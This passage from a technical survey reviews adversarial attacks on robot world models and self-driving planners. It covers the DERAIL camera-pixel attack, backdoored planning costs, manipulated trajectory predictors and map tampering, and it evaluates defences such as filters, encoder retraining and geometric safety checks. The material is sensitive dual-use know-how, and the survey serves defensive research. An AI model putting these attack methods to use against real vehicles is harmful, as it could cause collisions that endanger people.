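As a side effect, blocking the state gradient keeps the intermediate states close to where the current actions already lead, however far that is from the goal. For example, suppose that states lie on a line, $F(s,a) = s + a$, the start is 0, the goal is 3, and a three-step plan currently has all its actions and intermediate states at 0. The first two steps match perfectly, and the last one misses by 3. With all gradients available, the last mismatch pulls $s_2$ towards the goal, which creates a mismatch between $s_1$ and $s_2$ that then changes the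 second action. With the state gradient blocked, the last mismatch changes only the last action.

Psenka and colleagues correct this with a second term that compares every one-step prediction with the goal:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert F(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert F(\bar s_t, a_t) - g \rVert^2 .$$

In the example, the gradient now pulls all three actions towards 3. This pull is greedy, because the cost is lowest when the plan jumps to the goal in the first step and stays there. But a robot behind a wall may have to move away from the goal first. GRASP adds random noise to the intermediate states to help find such detours, and at regular intervals it takes ordinary gradient steps through the full chain of predictions.

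These ordinary steps use the state gradients that GRASP otherwise blocks. They can't alter the states freely, since each state now comes from the preceding actions, but Agrawal and colleagues observed that the steps can still find actions that exploit the model's errors. Removing them, however, reduced success from 59.0% to 1.6% in a test on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position.

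The next table compares planners on longer versions of Push-T, with 500 trials per setting. Each entry gives the success rate and the median planning time of successful trials. LatCo is an older method that also treats states as variables but doesn't block any gradients.

| Steps | CEM | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% / 35.3 s | 51.0% / 18.0 s | 15.0% / 598.0 s | 59.0% / 8.5 s |
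| 50 | 30.2% / 96.2 s | 37.6% / 76.3 s | 4.2% / 1,114.7 s | 43.4% / 15.2 s |
| 60 | 7.2% / 83.1 s | 16.4% / 146.5 s | 2.0% / 231.5 s | 26.2% / 49.1 s |
| 70 | 7.8% / 156.1 s | 12.0% / 103.1 s | 0% | 16.0% / 79.9 s |
| 80 | 2.8% / 132.2 s | 6.4% / 161.3 s | 0% | 10.4% / 58.9 s |

GRASP is the fastest planner at every plan length and has the highest success rate on plans of 50 steps or more, though it fails nine times in ten at 80 steps. On plans of 10 to 30 steps, its success rate is about the same as CEM's or slightly lower. When Psenka and colleagues stopped blocking the state gradient on 40-step plans, success fell from 59.0% to 46.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap over 500 trials, but they appear to have removed the goal term in the same test, so the effect of blocking alone is unclear.

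A more serious limitation is that Psenka and colleagues measured success inside the learned model. A plan that reaches the goal only because the model is wrong would count as a success, and this is the failure that blocking should prevent. The results show that GRASP quickly solves the model's version of the task, but the plans would have to be run in the simulator to see how many work.

### Adversarial training of the world model

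Agrawal and colleagues change the model instead of the planner. They continue training the predictor on states and actions altered to increase its error:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta_z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_z,\; \lVert\delta_a\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \lVert F_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 \Big].$$

A single gradient step approximates the inner maximum. The target $z_{t+1}$ stays the same, so the model learns to make nearly the same prediction when its input changes slightly. This removes many of the local minima where a gradient planner could get stuck. If the allowed change to the state is too large, the model learns to ignore real differences, and planning gets worse.

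For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues also trained the model on the planner's own action sequences, paired with the correct outcomes from a simulator. The table shows success rates over 50 problems per task, with the robot replanning as it moved.

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | After training on the planner's own actions | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
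| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training helped on every task, while training on the planner's own actions helped only on PointMaze, so missing data is probably not the main cause of the failures. Gradient descent also took less than a tenth as long as CEM. However, it solved only three more of the 50 PointMaze problems than CEM did, and there are no results for CEM with the retrained model, which might have improved CEM's performance too.

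These rates can't be compared with GRASP's, because GRASP had to commit to a whole plan at once and was scored using the model. GRASP works with an existing model. Adversarial training leaves the planner unchanged but needs access to the model's weights and training data. The two methods could be combined, and Psenka and colleagues suggest that a model with smoother state gradients might make many of GRASP's extra steps unnecessary.

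### Tests against a deliberate attacker

Neither paper tests its remedy against an attacker. Agrawal and colleagues mention protection against adversaries only as a possible benefit.

In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) have since attacked the version of DINO-WM that has the adversarially trained predictor. Their attacker knows the model's weights and can change each pixel of the camera image by up to 8/255. In one attack, the attacker picks another situation and adjusts the current image until the encoder gives it a similar code, so the robot plans from the wrong position. On Wall, the squared distance between the codes of the attacked and original images was 79% of the squared distance between the two situations' codes. A simpler attack, which pushes the code as far as possible from the correct one, sharply reduced planning success on all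 the models they tested it on.

The likely reason is that Agrawal and colleagues protected the predictor against small changes in the code, while their encoder stayed fixed. A barely visible change to the image can make such an encoder produce a very different code, far outside the range used in training. Rathbun and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the encoder gives the same code to images of two situations in which an action has different results, no predictor can be right about both. When they trained predictors directly on attacked images, resistance hardly improved and performance on clean images fell.

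Retraining the encoder worked much better. Rathbun and colleagues trained it to give an attacked image the same encoding that the original encoder gave the clean one. Under the same kinds of attack, planning success with DINO-WM and another model, LeWM, returned almost to normal. Like the defences tested on Atari games, this defence protects only against small pixel changes, not against an added wall or a hostile robot.

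Two other papers use triggers to attack planning with world models. *When the World Lies* (2026) plants a backdoor that changes the cost function that CEM minimises, so planners that don't use gradients are also vulnerable. *TRAP* (2026) attacks the planner's ranking of possible futures while the robot is running.

GRASP's blocking offers no obvious protection against these attacks. It changes how the planner uses the network but leaves the network unchanged, so an attacker with the weights can still compute every gradient. GRASP also takes the starting state $s_0$ as given, even when it comes from an altered camera image.

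## Gradient attacks on learned driving planners

A self-driving car plans a trajectory, a short list of positions and headings for the next few seconds. Many systems do this in stages. A detector finds the surrounding vehicles in camera or lidar data, a tracker follows them over time, a predictor forecasts where they will go, and a planner chooses the car's own trajectory. An end-to-end planner replaces most of these stages with a network that maps camera images to a trajectory.

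Predictors and planners both output trajectories, but an attack on the planner changes the car's own path directly, while an attack on the predictor changes it only if the planner reacts to the wrong forecast. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that a neighbouring car will change lanes, the planner may brake for no reason, or do nothing because the planned route doesn't go that way.

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022) describe an attack in which a second car alters its driving slightly so that the victim's predictor forecasts a path the attacker chose. The attack uses gradient descent on the second car's recent positions. Each position stays within 1 metre of normal, and speed and acceleration stay within the usual range for the dataset. In one test, the chosen path was 2.36 metres from the true path on average, and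 the forecast came within 0.14 metres of the chosen path. Computing each manoeuvre took between 13 and 162 seconds with the faster of two optimisers, so the attacker would have to prepare it in advance. The danger depends on how the victim's planner uses the forecast, which these distances don't measure.

### Tipping the scores

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four end-to-end planners that score a set of candidate trajectories and follow the highest-scoring one. Their attack, DERAIL, slightly alters the front camera image to change which candidate scores highest.

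Suppose a planner picks the higher-scoring of two candidates. One stays behind a slow car and covers 10 metres, and the other covers 25 metres and hits the car. The safe candidate scores 2.0 and the unsafe one 1.6. To get a gradient, DERAIL averages the two candidates, weighted by the softmax of their scores. The weights here are 0.60 and 0.40, so the average is 16.0 metres. If an image change lowers the safe candidate's score by 0.25 and raises the unsafe one's by the same amount, the average rises to only 17.9 metres. But the unsafe candidate now leads by 1.85 to 1.75, so the planner's actual choice jumps from 10 metres to 25.

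The attack follows the gradient of a weighted sum of three quantities, all computed from the averaged trajectory. If $x_t$ is the forward position at step $t$, $y_t$ the sideways position and $\Delta_t$ the distance covered between two steps, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aggr}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t - \gamma \sum_t |y_t|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |y_t| + \mu \max_t |y_t|,$$

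$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{brake}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \Delta_t + \lambda \sum_t (\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1})^2 .$$

The first rewards driving far and straight, the second drifting sideways, and the third slowing down jerkily. None includes the positions of other cars, so the attacker doesn't need to know them.

The three terms partly counteract each other. When Bouzidi and colleagues removed the first term, collisions fell for every planner, for one of them from 48.73% of scenes to 17.72%. Without the braking term, the attack lowered driving scores at least as much as the full attack for three of the four planners. The braking term therefore seems to add little, although they describe the full combination as consistently the best.

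### Results on four planners

Bouzidi and colleagues used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. In each scene, the planner outputs one trajectory, and a simulator moves the car along it while other traffic moves as recorded. The driving score is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise, it combines progress, comfort, direction and distance from danger, and the best possible score is 1.

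The table compares DERAIL with three other attacks, all limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255. One of the three raises the planner's training loss, and another pushes the image features away from their normal values. The third, DP-Attacker, comes from work on robot arms and raises a diffusion model's training loss. The table gives collision rates, and its last column shows the driving score before and after DERAIL.

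| Planner | No attack | Training loss | Image features | DP-Attacker | DERAIL | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.99% | 9.14% | 1.02% | 21.01% | 38.42% | 0.91 / 0.37 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.28% | 29.80% | 15.98% | 17.87% | 50.65% | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.51% | 30.72% | 11.19% | 30.83% | 45.04% | 0.83 / 0.22 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.90% | 8.01% | 5.66% | 7.54% | 25.82% | 0.83 / 0.50 |

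DERAIL causes the most collisions on every planner, so an attacker gains a lot by targeting unsafe motion instead of general error. The 60.4% that the paper's conclusion gives as the highest collision rate is actually the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road. In two recorded drives, DERAIL's gradient also partly aligned with a gradient designed to cause collisions, with average cosine similarities of 0.35 and 0.50. DP-Attacker's gradient was almost unrelated to that collision gradient.

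The paper also reports a 100% success rate on all four planners, but it counts any drop in the driving score as a success. By this rule, the feature attack on DiffusionDrive succeeded 44.29% of the time, although the average score rose slightly. The success rates of all the attacks are multiples of one seventieth, and the test used about half of a set of 136 drives. Each success is therefore probably a whole drive whose average score fell, so a 100% success rate is a much weaker result than an unsafe trajectory in every scene.

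The collision rates don't measure how often real cars would crash, because the simulator follows one attacked plan to its end. A real car would replan as it moved, and other drivers might brake or swerve. But an attacker who controls the camera feed could corrupt every new plan too.

Computing a separate attack for each image takes a second or two, which would make a live attack difficult. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore also computed a single set of pixel changes in advance and applied it to every image. On a smaller set of drives, it caused collisions in 34.7% of scenes for DiffusionDrive, 44.7% for GTRS-DP, 36.0% for GTRS-Aug and 15.2% for GTRS-Dense. Without an attack, the rates were between 0.9% and 14.7%. Bouzidi and colleagues don't say whether they tested the changes on different images from those used to compute them.

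A patch on another vehicle did less harm. Bouzidi and colleagues pasted it digitally onto the nearest suitable vehicle, covering half the vehicle's width and height in the image. Averaged over the drives, it raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, but GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. They optimised a separate patch for each drive and tested it on the same scenes, so these figures may overstate the effect of a patch printed in advance and used on an unfamiliar road.

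Attackers without access to the planner's weights would also do worse. Pixel changes computed for one GTRS planner raised collision rates for the other two by only about 1 to 6 percentage points in the combinations tested. Changes transferred between the GTRS planners and DiffusionDrive, which use different image encoders and resolutions, had almost no effect.

GTRS-Dense resisted attack best, which Bouzidi and colleagues attribute to its extra heads for scoring safety. Such heads don't guarantee protection, since GTRS-Aug has similar ones and still collided in 45% of scenes. Another possible reason is that the attack on the GTRS planners computes its gradient only through the imitation scores, which measure similarity to human driving. An attack on the combined score might do more damage.

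The attack also works with changes below 8/255. In a smaller test on GTRS-Aug, changes of 2/255 caused collisions in 30.4% of scenes, compared with 50.6% at 8/255 and 54.4% at both 16/255 and 32/255. The rate may level off because some scenes contain nothing to hit.

### What the sensitivity bound proves

Bouzidi and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation for these results. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest change to any pixel and $\Delta Z$ the resulting change in the image features. The encoder's sensitivity $L_{\mathcal{E}}$ limits how much the features can change, and a second factor, $A_{\mathcal{D}}$, limits how much the decoder can turn this into a change of trajectory:

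$$\lVert \Delta Z \rVert \le L_{\mathcal{E}}\,\epsilon, \qquad \lVert \tau_{\text{adv}} - \tau_{\text{clean}} \rVert \le A_{\mathcal{D}}\, L_{\mathcal{E}}\,\epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$, $L_{\mathcal{E}} = 100$ and $A_{\mathcal{D}} = 2$, for instance, the trajectory can't change by more than about 6.3 metres.

In a diffusion planner, $A_{\mathcal{D}}$ builds up over the denoising steps. Each step multiplies the existing difference between the attacked and clean trajectories by at most $a_k$, and adds at most $b_k \lVert \Delta Z \rVert$ because it also takes the altered features as input. DiffusionDrive takes two steps, and both trajectories start from the same noise, so the difference is at most $b_2 \lVert \Delta Z \rVert$ after the first step and $(a_1 b_2 + b_1)\lVert \Delta Z \rVert$ after the second.

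An upper bound of this kind can prove that a planner is safe, but not that it is vulnerable. A limit of 5 centimetres would mean that no attack of the size considered could do much harm. A limit of 6.3 metres only rules out larger changes. Even a planner that ignored its camera would satisfy it, although attacks on the camera images could never change its trajectory. The paper's claim that errors grow exponentially with the number of denoising steps has the same weakness, because its proof shows only that the upper limit grows. Bouzidi and colleagues also don't calculate $L_{\mathcal{E}}$ or $A_{\mathcal{D}}$ for the planners they attacked.

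The same problem leads to an error in the result for planners that choose from a fixed vocabulary. If the safe candidate leads a dangerous one by a margin $m$, and no score can change by more than $L_\phi \lVert \Delta Z \rVert$, the dangerous candidate can overtake only if

$$2 L_\phi \lVert \Delta Z \rVert > m, \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad \epsilon > \frac{m}{2 L_\phi L_{\mathcal{E}}} .$$

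The paper says that exceeding this threshold is sufficient for a switch, but the proof shows only that it is necessary. With the earlier margin of 0.4 and $L_\phi L_{\mathcal{E}} = 10$, the threshold is 0.02, or about 5/255. Below it, no attack can make the planner choose the dangerous candidate. At 8/255, this guarantee no longer applies, but there may still be no successful attack, because the image change that raises one score fastest may not lower the other.

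A defender can use the inequality as a certificate if the sensitivities can be computed reasonably tightly. The evidence that these four planners are vulnerable comes from the attacks, which found harmful image changes in many scenes.

### Large errors at real intersections

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, tested planners that receive tracked objects instead of images. The planners take in 97 numbers describing the car's motion, its position in the lane and the ten nearest road users, and output the car's own path over the next 20 steps.

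Three models were trained on recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. Two use behaviour cloning, which means they learn to copy what human drivers did. One is a simple feedforward network, and the other is a Transformer that processes each road user separately. The third has the same feedforward design but uses generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network tries to tell the model's paths from human ones and the model learns to make this difficult. "Adversarial" here refers to the competition between the two networks, not to attacks on the input.

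The researchers then ran the models in a test car at three crossings and attacked the 97 numbers directly, using either a single gradient step or ten steps of PGD. The table gives the distance in metres between the last predicted position and the car's actual position.

| Model | No attack | One step | PGD, crossing 1 | PGD, crossing 2 | PGD, crossing 3 | PGD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
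| Feedforward | 0.05 to 0.09 | 1.90 to 1.92 | 5.30 | 7.99 | 5.88 | 6.39 |
| Transformer | 0.04 to 0.08 | 1.89 to 1.93 | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.81 | 6.32 |
| GAIL-style | 0.05 to 0.08 | 1.92 to 2.95 | 5.85 | 7.97 | 5.27 | 6.36 |

All three models are accurate to a few centimetres without an attack and miss by more than 5 metres under PGD. Mohan and colleagues say that the feedforward model degrades most under PGD, but this is true only at crossing 2, where the difference is just 2 centimetres. The averages in the last column, calculated from their figures, differ by 7 centimetres. Their tests show that an accurate model can be fragile, but not that any of the three methods is more robust than the others.

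The size of the attack is also hard to interpret because every input could change by up to 0.05, whatever it measured. For the position of another car, that is 5 centimetres. For lane curvature, in the usual unit of inverse metres, it is enough to turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the large errors may therefore occur because the attack substantially changed the shape of the road in the model's input. Mohan and colleagues plan to attack each group of inputs separately, which would show how much of the error depends on curvature.

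These were open-loop tests, so the models' outputs never controlled the car. This made the tests safe, but a final error of 8 metres can't be converted into a crash rate. A plan that ends 5 metres behind the human driver's position may just mean gentle braking, while one that ends 1 metre to the side may lead into oncoming traffic. The tests also can't show whether a car that started to drift would correct itself or get into situations unlike the model's training data, where errors might grow.

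### Failures that a small disturbance removes

Perception errors that look harmless can also lead to a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such errors in a staged system with a detector, a tracker and a planner. They tested two planners, one that optimises its trajectory and one that follows a path using a standard model of driver behaviour. Neither planner is a neural network, and the search doesn't use gradients.

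The search first hides one vehicle at a time from the planner. If hiding a vehicle causes a collision, the search shortens the gap in that vehicle's detections until it is barely long enough to cause the collision. It then randomly restores some of the missing detections, with small errors in position and angle. It keeps a change if the car still crashes and the detector's overall score improves. The table gives the results for a standard detection score, where 1 is perfect.

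| Situation | Missed detections | Average position error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 of 682 | Below 0.01 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Turning left | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors of a few centimetres were enough to cause a collision. Most of the scores were better than 99% of the real detector's scores on ordinary recordings, so testing the detector alone would not reveal the danger.

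Sadeghi and colleagues then randomly perturbed these failures by hiding or restoring detections and adding noise to the positions. The share that still led to a crash fell quickly, while the detection scores stayed high for longer. They conclude that the failures are relatively isolated among the possible inputs. Each failure occupies a small region rather than a single point, which would have zero probability of occurring by chance under a continuous error distribution.

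The probability of an accidental crash is the total probability of all these regions,

$$P(\text{crash}) = \int_{F} p(e)\, de,$$

where $e$ is a combination of perception errors, $p(e)$ its probability density, and $F$ the set of combinations that cause a crash. A model trained on the detector's real errors gave the failures a high density, but a small region can have a high density and still be very unlikely. Suppose that a crash requires ten independent, normally distributed errors to be within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. No combination has a higher density than ten zeros, but the probability of landing in this region is about 1 in 100 billion.

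Nobody knows how many such regions there are, but there may be a great many. Sadeghi and colleagues say they can't establish whether the total probability is above or below a given safety limit. Before the search, they tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical errors in each situation caused no collisions. Even that result is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 3% at the 95% confidence level.

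The isolation of failing inputs is much less reassuring against a deliberate attacker, who can search for them instead of waiting for one to occur. Isolation helps mainly when the attacker can't control the input precisely. Someone who edits the camera feed can reproduce the exact pixel changes every time, but a printed patch looks different from every distance and angle, so it has to work across a range of inputs.

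The DERAIL results also suggest that failures of neural planners are not always isolated. One fixed set of pixel changes worked on many images, and adding random noise to the attacked images as a defence hardly helped the GTRS planners. The 2023 study examined other planners and a different kind of input, so its finding doesn't show that attacks on camera images are fragile.

### Defences with measured results

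Bouzidi and colleagues tested three simple filters that alter the camera images before they reach the planner. The table gives collision rates on the smaller set of drives.

| Planner | No attack | Attack, no filter | Colour changes | Smoothing | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.87% | 44.29% | 36.69% | 27.15% | 34.46% |
| GTRS-DP | 14.72% | 54.05% | 53.51% | 54.70% | 53.31% |
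| GTRS-Aug | 13.78% | 44.64% | 41.46% | 42.42% | 42.94% |
| GTRS-Dense | 11.12% | 37.27% | 37.64% | 38.77% | 41.16% |

Smoothing helped DiffusionDrive noticeably, but its collision rate was still about 30 times the normal rate. For the other planners, the filters made little difference or slightly increased collisions. There are no results for filtered images without an attack, so it is unknown how much smoothing worsens normal driving. The attacks were also computed without the filters, whereas an adaptive attacker would include them in the gradient calculation.

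Filters have worked better on maps. Many predictors use a map of lanes and crossings to forecast the movements of other cars. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues consider an attacker who alters the map on the server from which cars download it. Two of their four predictors read the map as an image of 100 by 100 pixels, and two read it as a list of points along each lane. The white-box attack changes image values by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or shifts the points by up to 1 unit in each coordinate. Across 9,040 road users, it raised the final error of the forecasts by 75% to 131%, while a black-box attack raised it by 24% to 88%.

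To protect the map images, Zheng and colleagues removed marks and filled gaps smaller than 3 by 3 pixels. To protect the lists of points, they smoothed each lane along its length. They tested both defences on ten driving scenarios. The errors below are final distances in metres for the best of ten forecasts, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Predictor | Map format | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence | Added error removed |
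|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Image | 2.64 | 5.02 | 2.75 | 95% |
| AgentFormer | Image | 5.13 | 9.31 | 5.27 | 97% |
| PGP | Points | 1.23 | 3.05 | 2.36 | 38% |
| LaPred | Points | 2.04 | 3.93 | 3.28 | 34% |

The near-complete recovery for image maps is a modest result, because every pixel in the original map is either 0 or 1, and rounding to the nearer value would completely remove any change of 0.03. Flipped pixels are harder to correct. Zheng and colleagues say that their filter works on these too, but their table covers only the small continuous changes. An attacker who knew about the filter could flip solid blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, which the filter would keep, and the paper's limit of 50 flipped pixels allows five such blocks.

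The idea of smoothing the points came from LaPred, whose first layer already combines neighbouring points. When Zheng and colleagues removed this layer and retrained the model, its final error under attack rose from 3.93 to 5.94 metres, while its error on clean maps rose only from 2.04 to 2.26. This is good evidence that smoothing helps against irregular shifts. Smoothing would probably help less against an attacker who moved a whole stretch of lane sideways, because the shifted lane would still be smooth.

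Zheng and colleagues say that neither defence does much harm on clean maps, but they give no figures. The claim is worth checking because LaPred's average error over the whole forecast was lower under attack with smoothing (1.01 metres) than on clean maps without it (1.10 metres). Either the 1.01-metre figure is wrong, or smoothing also changes LaPred's forecasts on clean maps. The experiments evaluate only forecasts, so they don't show how many dangerous manoeuvres either defence would prevent.

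### Adversarial training and other untested defences

None of these studies trained a driving planner on adversarial inputs, so they don't show how such a planner would score on clean or attacked inputs. Training against an attack like DERAIL would require generating new images throughout training. At one to two seconds per image, attacking 100,000 scenes once would take 28 to 56 hours on the single graphics card that Bouzidi and colleagues used.

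A module-by-module version would also alter the signals passed between parts of the system, such as the image features or the list of tracked cars, and train each part to tolerate these changes. It would have to include the image encoder, or it could fail in the same way as the world models whose encoder was left unprotected.

Training that takes less compute may still offer some protection. Bouzidi and colleagues credit GTRS-Aug's training on augmented images for its resistance to pixel changes computed for other planners, but that training didn't protect it from a direct attack.

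Bouzidi and colleagues suggest several other defences without testing them. One would limit the encoder's sensitivity, another would reduce the number of denoising steps, and a third would train the planner to keep wider margins between safe and dangerous candidates. Wider margins help only if the scores don't also become more sensitive. For example, scaling up all the scores would widen the margins but raise $L_\phi$ by the same factor, leaving the threshold $m/(2L_\phi L_{\mathcal{E}})$ unchanged.

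Their last suggestion is a safety check after the planner, which would use ordinary geometry instead of a network to reject a trajectory that hits something or leaves the road. The check wouldn't require retraining, and it would address the main weakness of all four planners, which is that they follow the highest-scoring candidate without checking it.

How well the check works would depend on its inputs. Checking only speed and steering would miss many attacks, because Mohan and colleagues found that attacked trajectories often remain smooth while leaving the lane. The check also needs the positions of other cars and the edges of the road. If this information comes from the attacked camera, the check may accept the same dangerous trajectory, so an independent sensor such as lidar would be safer. Even then, small perception errors could make a geometric check fail, as they did the planner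 in Sadeghi and colleagues' left-turn example.

The car also needs something safe to do when the check rejects a trajectory. It could try the next-best candidate, but the attack may have raised the scores of many unsafe ones. If it stops instead, an attacker who can repeatedly cause rejections can keep the car from moving.
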